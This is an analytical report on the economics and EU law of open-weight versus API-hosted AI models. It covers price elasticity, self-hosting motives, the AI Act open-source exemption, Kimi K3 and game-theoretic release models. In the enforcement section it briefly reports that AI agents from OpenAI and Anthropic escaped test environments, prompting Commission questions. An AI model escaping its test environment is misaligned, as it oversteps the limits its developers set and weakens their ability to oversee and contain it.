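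Counting all users who switch can be badly misleading, because most users do no harm in either channel. Suppose 1 percent of users intend misuse and cause all the harm, with the same values of h, h′ and H as before. If 2 percent of ordinary customers and 30 percent of misusers switch, total switching is only about 2.3 percent, far below the limit, but harm rises by a quarter. If instead 40 percent of ordinary customers and only 10 percent of misusers switch, harm falls by a quarter, even though the provider loses much of its business. The share in the formula therefore has to weight each user by the harm they cause.

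People intent on misuse have good reasons to switch to self-hosting first. A filter may add a cent per million tokens to an ordinary customer's bill, but it blocks a misuser's request entirely, and a discount can't make up for that. Misusers also gain more from leaving no log with a provider. However, self-hosting takes equipment and some skill, so an impulsive or unskilled misuser may give up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the type of misuse, since a fraud gang can hire a technician and a teenager looking for a poison recipe usually can't.

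### When an unequal burden is efficient

Users compare their own costs and mostly ignore the harm that their choice does to others. A tax can correct this by charging users of each channel for the harm it causes. Suppose API use causes expected harm worth $0.10 per million tokens and self-hosted use causes $0.40. With taxes at those rates, self-hosters pay $0.30 more tax per million tokens than API users, which is efficient because it equals the extra harm to others. A company then hosts its own model only if, before tax, doing so is worth at least $0.30 more per million tokens to it than using the API.

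A $0.30 tax per million tokens on the API alone encourages companies to switch to self-hosting, the more harmful channel. If self-hosting costs a company $0.20 more per million tokens than the API, the company saves $0.10 by switching to avoid the tax. But it then uses $0.20 more in resources and does $0.30 more harm, so society loses $0.50 per million tokens, and the government doesn't collect the tax. If the two channels were equally harmful, society would still lose the $0.20 in wasted resources.

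The government often can't tax self-hosting because it doesn't know who does it. The best tax on the API is then lower than the harm from API use. It equals h − DH, where h is the harm from API use, H is the harm from the same amount of self-hosted use, and D is the share of lost API use that moves to self-hosting. If h is $0.10, H is $0.40 and D is 10 percent, the best tax is $0.06. If D is 25 percent, the best tax is zero, because one in four users who leave the API switches to self-hosting and then does as much harm as all four did before.

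Unlike a tax, a safety duty makes the remaining use safer. Suppose a filter costs $0.01 per million tokens and prevents $0.05 of harm. Requiring API providers to use it is worthwhile as long as few dangerous users leave. The same requirement would cost self-hosters as much but prevent almost no harm, because those who mean harm will switch the filter off. In this case, the burden should be unequal even if the two channels were equally harmful to begin with.

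### How strongly users respond to price

To apply these formulas, a regulator needs to know how many users would switch because of a given cost, and where they would go. Economists measure the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in use when a price rises by 1 percent. The most cited estimates for AI come from Demirer and colleagues, who used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, each for one model on one host. They compared hosts of the same open-weight model, which change their prices often enough to study.

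The first estimate of price elasticity, −0.55, doesn't account for better models costing more and attracting more use. Comparing hosts only within the same model changes it to −1.08. The preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and each model's changing popularity, is −1.11. A host that raises its price by 10 percent while its competitors don't would therefore lose roughly 10 percent of its traffic, which is a modest loss given that those competitors sell the same weights.

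The figure describes customers moving from one host to another, not leaving hosted models for a private server. A rule that raised every host's price at once would give customers no cheaper host to move to, and Demirer and colleagues expect the response of the whole market to be considerably weaker than −1.11. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software rather than human choice, since it sends many requests to a host partly on the basis of price. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and say they can't fully rule out that demand influenced prices. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* still used the study's elasticities in October 2026. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by a commentator writing as whoisnnamdi, also found an elasticity of almost exactly one in OpenRouter data, but price explained only 18 percent of the variation in a model's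 use.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, addresses the choice between open and closed models more directly. It uses weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely changed in that time, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by company and tier, such as "flagship" or "value." When one product's price rose by 10 percent, use of another product of the same kind, open or closed, rose by about 1.3 percent on average, while use of a product of the other kind rose by less than 0.1 percent.

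Those figures are for a price rise on a single product. Lisk's estimates also imply that if every closed model became 10 percent more expensive, as with the $0.30 on $3, use of closed models would fall by a little over 1 percent and use of open ones would rise by a little under 1 percent. For ordinary customers, these shifts are far below the 20 percent limit in the example.

The direction of Lisk's result is more reliable than its size. OpenRouter's data excludes people who use AI elsewhere or not at all, so Lisk had to assume their share of the market and chose half. At two-thirds, the model gives the implausible result that higher prices increase demand. A product's average price also falls when customers shift to a cheaper model within it, so demand caused some of the price changes. Most importantly for displacement, the assumed half includes self-hosting, so the data doesn't show whether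 a customer who leaves is running a model privately or has stopped using AI.

In summer 2026, OpenRouter's customers reacted strongly to a much larger price change. OpenAI discounted two of its three new GPT-5.6 models there, Luna and Terra, from July 27 to August 14 and kept the third, Sol, at full price. On July 30, it also cut list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, bringing the total reductions to 90 and 60 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra, compared with 1.1 times for Sol. If the price cuts caused the entire increase for Luna and Terra, the price elasticities were about −1.1 for Luna and −1.9 for Terra.

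Sol is a fairly good comparison for Luna and Terra because it came out on the same day, and its use jumped when OpenAI halved its price on August 17. About three-quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models, but OpenRouter didn't separate open competitors from closed ones. Most competitors' traffic also grew in absolute terms, so many customers may have added a model without dropping another. About 32 percent of the discount's users were still using the models in the six days after it ended. That is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed at the old price, since Luna's list price was still 80 percent below its original level.

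These cuts also show how hard it would be to detect the effect of a modest rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens and Terra costs $2, so their list prices fell by $0.80 and $0.50 in one day. Axios names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as a source of pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. If a $3 model were priced close to cost, a 20 percent saving would be about $0.60, twice a $0.30 compliance cost, and customers might never notice the rule.

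### Why users stay when a cheaper model is available

Far more people would have used open-weight models in 2025 if they had chosen only on price and test scores. Nagle and Yue checked every closed model on OpenRouter each week from June to August that year and often found an open model that scored higher and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B was cheaper and scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but got much less use. Moving all traffic from such closed models to the better open ones would have cut average prices by about 70 percent and raised average scores by 14 percent.

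Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why customers didn't move. Tests may miss qualities that matter in practice, and companies may have spent months adapting their software to one model. Some want a large supplier they can hold responsible. Others may not know that a better model exists, or may wrongly believe that a Chinese model on an American host sends their data to China. It isn't possible to tell from the usage data which explanations are right, but customers' response to a one-sided rule depends on the answer. Customers with good reasons to stay will put up with a small extra cost, while those who have never looked at the alternatives might start looking when a rule annoys them, and find savings much larger than the cost of the rule.

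Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to use open models. Large firms seem to stick to one model more in the Microsoft Azure records that Demirer and colleagues studied. In mid-2025, more than half of the firms there used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their requests to a single model. An earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025), found that apps commonly used several models at once. But Azure's customers were choosing almost entirely among OpenAI's models at the time, so their habits are weak evidence of how readily they would adopt an open-weight one. Azure's records would also no longer include a firm that moved everything to its own servers.

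Users move quickly to a better model, but often to one from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models fell little. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add new use without taking much from other models.

New models can also shift usage across the whole market. Open-weight models had about 25 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent again in December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI. By June 2026 open-weight models had well over half of the traffic, and Tunguz describes their use surging with each group of new releases. If a government had imposed a rule on open models in September 2025, a simple before-and-after comparison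 would have shown users leaving them, even if the rule had no effect. To isolate the rule's effect, a researcher would need to compare the users it covered with similar users it didn't cover.

### What self-hosters say they want

Usage data leaves out private machines, so the best evidence on why people self-host is what they write about it. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read 134 of the most discussed posts and their comments.

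Cost was one motive, but the forum's members disagreed about whether running models at home saved money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest API. These totals equal $0.0025 and $0.05 per million tokens, both far below the prices in the example above, though the home figure excludes the price of the computer. Another member calculated that an Apple machine would have to run at its limit for six years before it paid for itself compared with OpenAI's models. These are two individuals' estimates for different setups, but they fit the break-even formula. A hobbyist who already owns a gaming computer can experiment with small models for almost nothing, while someone who has to buy a machine may never recover the money.

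Much of the discussion was about control. Members complained that companies changed the models behind their APIs without notice and broke software that depended on them. One was building a therapy tool and wanted to keep patients' information on a local machine. These people may have a strongly negative v in the formula, and would self-host even if the API were cheaper. A rule that slightly raised API prices wouldn't affect them, because they already self-host. A duty to store every API request would give others like them a reason to self-host too.

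The obstacles to self-hosting were practical. Members found the software hard to install and open models generally weaker than closed ones, especially in languages other than English. Some thought APIs were still cheaper for very long texts because large providers use their machines more efficiently. Since early 2025, open models have improved and installation has probably become easier, so these obstacles may deter fewer people now.

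Some members left hosted services directly because of filters, which they called paternalistic, and wanted versions of models that refuse nothing. They described uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play, which are mostly legal. Blocking such requests on hosted services can therefore drive away people who pose little danger. Members also doubted that rules on open models would stop criminals. They predicted that if official download sites had to remove models, people would get them from less trustworthy sources.

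Lee and colleagues didn't try to count how many people each motive influenced, and the forum attracts enthusiasts, most of whom had already chosen self-hosting. The study can identify what belongs in v but not how large v is for a typical company. It provides even less information about dangerous users, since someone who self-hosts to commit fraud or build a weapon is unlikely to post their reasons on Reddit.

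## The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on the developer of a free, downloadable model than on the developer of an identical model available only through a paid API. The waived duties are mostly paperwork, and the exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

The Act places most duties for a model on its provider, normally the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how the Commission interprets the rules it enforces, a company puts a model on the market when it opens an API, uploads the weights to a public site or installs a copy on a customer's own machines. The basic duties therefore cover every deployment channel, and only the exemption treats the channels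 differently.

### Which models have which duties

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if it generates text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. A common estimate of training compute is six FLOP per active parameter per training token. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on 2 trillion tokens used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. With 3 trillion tokens, it would have used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and would probably count.

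The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four basic duties for developers. Paragraph 2 exempts them from the two documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a matching exemption for open-source models.

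| Duty | Closed model, or license that doesn't qualify | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, including training and test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
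| Representative in the EU, for developers elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Developers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train them. A novelist, for example, can't find out from the weights whether the developer trained on her books.

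The last column applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and hacking. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, though it can argue that its model poses no large-scale risk.

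The exemption ends there because publishing a model can substitute for some documentation but not for safety work. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when everyone can inspect its weights. Still, the duties in the last column fit open-weight models poorly. A developer that has published the weights can no longer protect them from theft, and it learns of incidents on other people's machines only if someone reports them.

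Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. It exempts free and open-source systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules. A free spam filter would normally be exempt, but a free program that ranks job applicants would not, because the Act treats most hiring software as high-risk. A free chatbot must still let people know they are talking to a machine. The exemption doesn't cover the general-purpose model inside the product, which has to qualify for exemption under Article 53.

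### Licenses and payment

Many licenses that developers call open don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission requires that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A license fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies above a certain number of users to get a separate license. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, require this of companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

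A license can require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. Developers may verify users before a download, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. But verification would control little beyond the first download, because verified users must be free to pass the model on.

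The condition that a model be free of charge has a weaker legal basis. Article 53 doesn't mention payment, so the Commission relies on recital 103, part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't bind anyone by itself. The guidelines don't bind courts either. For now, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support to use the model, or offers the model only on its own paid platform. Paid advertisements on an otherwise free platform also count as payment, as does requiring users to hand over personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no money from it.

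A developer can keep the exemption if it gives its model away and sells optional extras, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features. It can presumably also sell API access to a model whose weights are free to download, since nobody has to buy it. The exemption therefore depends on whether the weights are available, and it applies even if most customers never download them. A translation firm that buys tokens from the developer of an exempt model has no right to the documentation it could demand from the developer of a closed model.

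### A small model, downloaded or rented

Suppose a European start-up trains the 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and publishes everything the exemption requires under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license without commercial restrictions. Training takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes it a general-purpose model, but the systemic-risk threshold is nearly 80 times higher. The start-up still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It doesn't need to prepare test records for the authorities or a manual for other companies, although it has to publish the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements to qualify for the exemption. It can sell optional support without losing the exemption.

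If the start-up instead keeps the weights and charges for an API, it has all four basic duties. The model is the same, and the API version is probably safer, since the start-up keeps control of it. Judged on harm alone, the exemption favors the wrong channel, so some other benefit of publishing has to justify it. The distortion is probably small, however, because documentation is a largely fixed cost for each model. It doesn't make any single request more expensive, so few customers would notice it. It matters more to the start-up when it decides what to release.

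### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, through its own app and API only. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), already called it an open model and promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot met that deadline, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. But K3 could not have qualified for the exemption during those eleven days, because its weights were not yet public.

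K3 probably doesn't qualify now either, because the guidelines give separate commercial licenses for specific uses as an example of a term that disqualifies a model, and K3's license seems to include such a term. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it uses K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have made more than $20 million in any twelve months. Companies that run K3 only for themselves don't need one, however large they are. The blog Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

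The earlier Kimi K2 had a milder license. Its only addition to a standard open-source license was a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*). That looks like a form of credit, which the guidelines allow, so K2 may well qualify for the exemption.

K3 is also close to the threshold for systemic risk, and probably over it. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that K3's predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and was initially trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). If Moonshot trained it on the same number of tokens, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent short of the threshold. About 16 trillion tokens would be enough to reach it, and the total must also include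 later training and the computing used to generate private synthetic data. Moonshot would have had to use unusually little data for a model of this size to stay below the threshold. However, the guidelines allow an error of 30 percent in such estimates, so a developer this close could honestly report a figure on either side.

Under the guidelines, a developer that distills a model from another model's answers doesn't count the compute used to train the original. The distilled model can therefore be more capable than its counted compute suggests, and if it fell below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it individually. Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5's answers.

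If K3 does pose systemic risk, Moonshot has every duty in the table, and even a fully open license wouldn't change that. Being in Beijing doesn't exempt it. A developer can avoid the role of provider by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution, and the duties then pass to a company that builds the model into a product there. But Moonshot's license is open to "any person." K3 was also released too late for the transition period, which gives developers of models released before August 2, 2025, two more years to comply. K2, released in July 2025, qualifies.

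### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

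The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests for information later that month. The date was August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests asked developers of leading models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

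The requests about training data matter most for open-source developers, because an open license doesn't exempt them from the training-data duty. A company that had published its weights and assumed it had no other obligations could have received one. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received requests, though Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some are Chinese.

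On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said enforcement always starts with requests for information and investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 16 the AI Office also briefed an official advisory forum on its enforcement work.

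If the Commission had trouble getting a full account from two companies that run their models on their own machines, it will have more trouble with open-weight models, whose developers see little of how people use them. A recall order would also be less effective, because it wouldn't reach the copies of K3 that others have already downloaded. None of the publicly reported steps has tested where the exemption ends, so developers with unusual licenses still have only the guidelines to rely on.

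### Whether openness earns the exemption

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and publishing the weights and basic information already makes a model transparent.

Open-weight models help research because outsiders can study them without the developer's permission and publish what they find. They also create price competition among hosts, although the developer earns little from it and still pays for any paperwork the law requires. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. The exemption saves much less, because those figures cover far more than the documentation that Article 53(2) waives. The saving could still matter to a university group or a start-up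 that gives its model away.

The transparency argument is stronger for waiving the manual than for waiving the technical file. A company building on an open model can read the published information and test the weights itself, so a separate manual would add little. But the technical file for the authorities covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what it found, which the weights don't show. The Commission accepts that weights reveal little about training data, so it still requires a summary of that data. The same reasoning would justify requiring at least the test records. A developer that has already tested its model would spend little on sending the results to the AI Office, and one that hasn't would have to say so.

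Critics object that companies advertise openness while withholding the information that would make it useful, a practice often called open-washing. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, is stricter than the Act. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most well-known open-weight models do not meet this definition.

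Yew and colleagues class such conduct as a form of "avoision," which lies between avoiding a law and breaking it. Avoision must comply with the letter of the law, go against its purpose and make economic sense for the company. They sort it by how much of the AI Act the company escapes. A company can arrange its business so that the Act doesn't apply at all, claim an exemption that wasn't meant for it, or stay in a category with lighter duties. They compare claiming such an exemption to Japan's use of a scientific exception in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

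Developers of open-weight models could do the equivalent of each of these. A developer could exclude the EU in its license and leave the duties to whichever company builds the model into a European product. It could publish weights that few people can interpret, keep quiet about how it trained them and sell the better version. Or it could stop training just below 10²⁵ FLOP. But Yew and colleagues describe what a rational company might do, and they say there was still little evidence of companies doing it under the AI Act.

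The guidelines came out a month after the paper and made the exemption harder to abuse. A company can no longer rely on a license that bars competitors or large users, and an API without published weights clearly doesn't qualify. But the law still lets a developer qualify by publishing weights under a compliant license and describing its data in a summary, even if it keeps its safety tests secret. Calling this a false claim of openness is fair as a criticism of the word "open," but the developer has not misled the Commission, and the fault lies in the requirements of Article 53(2).

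### Cybersecurity and product liability law

Two other EU laws from 2024 also give open-source software special treatment, but under different conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network, including software. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless.

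| | Commercial download | Online service | Non-commercial open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models below systemic risk | Basic duties, reduced if the license is free and nobody has to pay | Basic duties, reduced only if the weights are also free to download | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Covered only as part of a product that needs it to work | Not covered, with light duties for organizations that support such projects |
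| Product Liability Directive | Covered | Covered | Not covered, but a company that builds it into a product can be liable |

The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter with downloaded software than with websites, the reverse of the AI Act. If a company sells an AI writing assistant as a program for the customer's computer, it must design the program securely and fix flaws for years. If the program sends text to a model on the company's servers and can't work without it, the law covers those servers too. A writing assistant that exists only as a website is mostly outside this law, though other EU cybersecurity rules may apply to its operator. The difference makes practical sense because only a website's operator can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

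The Product Liability Directive comes closest to treating the channels equally. Its preamble states that software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A patient injured by faulty dosing software would have the same claim against its maker whether the hospital ran the program on its own server or reached it through an API. If the maker had built the program on a free model from volunteers, the patient could claim against the maker but not the volunteers. If the hospital had instead downloaded the volunteers' model and used it directly, the patient might have no manufacturer to claim against, only an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital. The directive also covers only individuals, so a bank that loses money because of a faulty model cannot claim under it. Even individuals can claim only for certain losses, mainly injury, damage to private property and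 loss of private data.

Both laws exclude open-source software only if it is non-commercial, and they define commercial activity slightly differently from the AI Act. Under the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, one sign of commercial activity is a platform through which the maker earns money from other services. A developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid API could be treated as providing the model without payment under the AI Act but as acting commercially under the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither law was written with bare model weights in mind, and both describe open-source software by its source code, so courts may first have to decide whether a file of weights is software.

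The laws also take effect at different times. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of its other duties begin on December 11, 2027. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the old national rules until parliament acts. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so K3, released in July, stays under the 1985 directive. That directive doesn't mention software, and courts and scholars have disagreed about whether it treats a program as a product.

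## How developers change what they release when openness is exempt

The EU's exemption makes it slightly cheaper to publish a model than to keep it closed, so it could lead a developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, or to disclose just enough to qualify. Three recent papers use game theory to study how AI developers react to rules like this one. Their results rest on illustrative numbers rather than data, so developers' release decisions in 2025 and 2026 are an important check on them.

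### A required level of openness and a penalty for missing it

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a developer and a specialist. The developer has already trained a general-purpose model, which the specialist adapts to a field such as law or medicine and sells.

A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for falling short. The penalty could be a fine or the cost of meeting duties that open models are exempt from, as in the EU. The developer and the specialist then agree how to divide their revenue. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (every component public, with no limits on use). Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve it.

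A more open model costs the specialist less to adapt, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running it. The developer pays less of that cost, but it has to pay to document and release the model and can't charge as much for access. In return, its reputation improves somewhat.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Openness the developer chooses | Result |
| θ | Openness the regulator requires | 0.6 |
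| p | Penalty for falling short | 0.05 |
| α₀ | Model's performance before adaptation | 0.1 |
| α₁ | Performance after adaptation, which also equals sales revenue | Result |
| δ | Developer's share of revenue if the model is closed | Result of bargaining |
| ε | Reputation benefit of openness | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of running the model | 0.05 |

The two profits are

Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω is below θ

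Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The specialist improves the model until any further improvement would cost more than it earns. That happens at

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The developer anticipates this when it chooses how open to be. Its best choice is one of four options: staying almost closed, meeting the threshold exactly, opening fully, or picking an intermediate level that solves a quadratic equation. The quadratic printed in the paper doesn't follow from the specialist's formula, apparently because of a sign error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the example, where no intermediate level is best.

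Without a rule, the two players in the example agree that the developer gets 53 percent. The developer keeps the model almost closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each earns about 0.048. With the rule, the developer meets the threshold of 0.6 and its share rises to 97 percent. But that share applies only to the part of the model that stays closed, so the developer actually gets about 39 percent of the revenue. The adapted model's performance is

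0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6)/2 = 0.2746

The developer and the specialist both earn more with the rule than without it. The developer gets 0.1230 in revenue and reputation, pays 0.06 for the release and 0.0055 for running the model, and keeps 0.0575. The specialist gets 0.1681, pays 0.0508 for adaptation and 0.0082 for running the model, and keeps 0.1090.

The developer and the specialist couldn't have reached this outcome without the penalty. If the specialist had agreed to the 97 percent share without it, the developer would have kept the model closed and earned 0.092, leaving the specialist 0.003. With the penalty, staying closed earns the developer only 0.042, less than the 0.0575 it gets by opening. The specialist therefore knows the developer will open the model and can accept the deal.

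### Why the model's starting performance matters

The smallest penalty that makes the developer open its model is the difference between its closed and open profits, which is 0.092 − 0.0575 = 0.0345 in the example. The profit formulas give a general version:

p* = α₀θ(1 + δ − c − ε) − (α₁ − α₀)[εθ + (δ − c)(1 − θ)]

The first part is what the developer loses by opening its existing model, and it grows with the model's starting performance. The second part is what the developer gains from the specialist's improvements. It doesn't grow, because the specialist improves strong and weak models by the same amount. The penalty therefore has to be larger for a better model.

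The table holds the developer's share at 97 percent to show this effect, although in practice the two players would renegotiate it under each rule.

| Openness required | Smallest penalty that opens a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Smallest penalty that opens a strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.348 |
| 0.6 | 0.035 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.065 | None |

With the weak model, a regulator can change how open the release is by adjusting either the threshold or the penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 makes the developer open the model further. Raising it to 0.8 makes the developer close the model again, and the regulator would then need a penalty of about 0.07 to make the developer reopen it.

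With the strong model, a higher penalty leads the developer to open the model only if the openness threshold is low. Above a threshold of about 0.54, the developer would lose money by complying, so it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. Raising the penalty then reduces its profit without making the model more open, and a penalty above 0.92 makes the developer withdraw the model. The regulator can get the model opened only by lowering the threshold. The conference version, *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, likewise concludes that the model's starting performance determines whether the threshold or the penalty will change the release.

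Qiu and colleagues' formula for the smallest effective penalty assumes that the adapted model is equally good whether or not the developer opens the original. In the paper's example, their formula puts this penalty at 0.109 or higher, so it wrongly predicts that a developer facing a penalty of 0.05 would stay closed. The formula above includes the specialist's improvements and matches the example.

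In the EU, the penalty is roughly the cost of the documentation that an open model doesn't need. That cost is small compared with the revenue of a successful closed model. The penalty is zero for models with systemic risk, because the exemption doesn't apply to them. If the game is roughly right, the exemption can affect release decisions only for models that would earn little as closed products.

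The game also reduces openness to one number that combines weights, training data, code and license terms, although a developer can be more open with some of these than others. It has no competing developers. It treats better performance as good for everyone and leaves out misuse, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether opening a particular model would be wise.

### When a specialist learns to use one model

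A developer's choice also depends on whether its customers will stay. Xu, Wang and colleagues study this over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026). In the first period, an established developer is the only supplier. It chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, and a specialist adapts its model. In the second, a rival offers a comparable model at the low fee, and the specialist chooses between the two.

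Using a model teaches the specialist's staff where it fails and how to test it, which makes that model cheaper to adapt next time. Openness has a mixed effect. It makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt now, which increases use and learning, but some of what the developer publishes, such as training scripts, also works with the rival's model. If both suppliers charge the low fee in the second period, the specialist stays when

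kQ ≥ η

where k is the strength of learning, Q is the amount of adaptation in the first period and η is the developer's openness. In the paper's main example, each unit of use earns the specialist 5 before fees, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and η can be anything up to 1.5. Q is then (1 + η)(5 − fee)/2. The paper's formulas give three strategies:

| Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | Openness (η) | Supplier in the second period |
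|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Established developer |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Established developer |

When learning is weak, the developer would have to give up too much to keep the specialist, so it opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the specialist leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the specialist by publishing much less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee. The specialist then uses the model so heavily that its experience keeps it from leaving, even though the developer publishes a lot. Stronger customer loyalty can therefore make a developer either less or more open, depending on how strong that loyalty already is.

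### How a full-openness mandate can raise fees

Suppose k is 0.26 and a regulator requires full openness. Before the mandate, the developer charges 0.5, chooses an openness of 1.41 and keeps the specialist. Under the mandate, it would lose the specialist even if it still charged 0.5. First-period adaptation would be 2.5 × 4.5/2 = 5.625, and 0.26 times that is 1.46, just below the 1.5 needed. Since a low fee no longer keeps the specialist, the developer raises its fee to 2.5.

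The higher fee outweighs the small gain in openness, so adaptation in the first period falls from 5.42 to 3.13. In the second period it rises from 13.55 to 14.06, because the specialist switches to a rival that is now easier to adopt. Total welfare (all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this outcome an openness trap.

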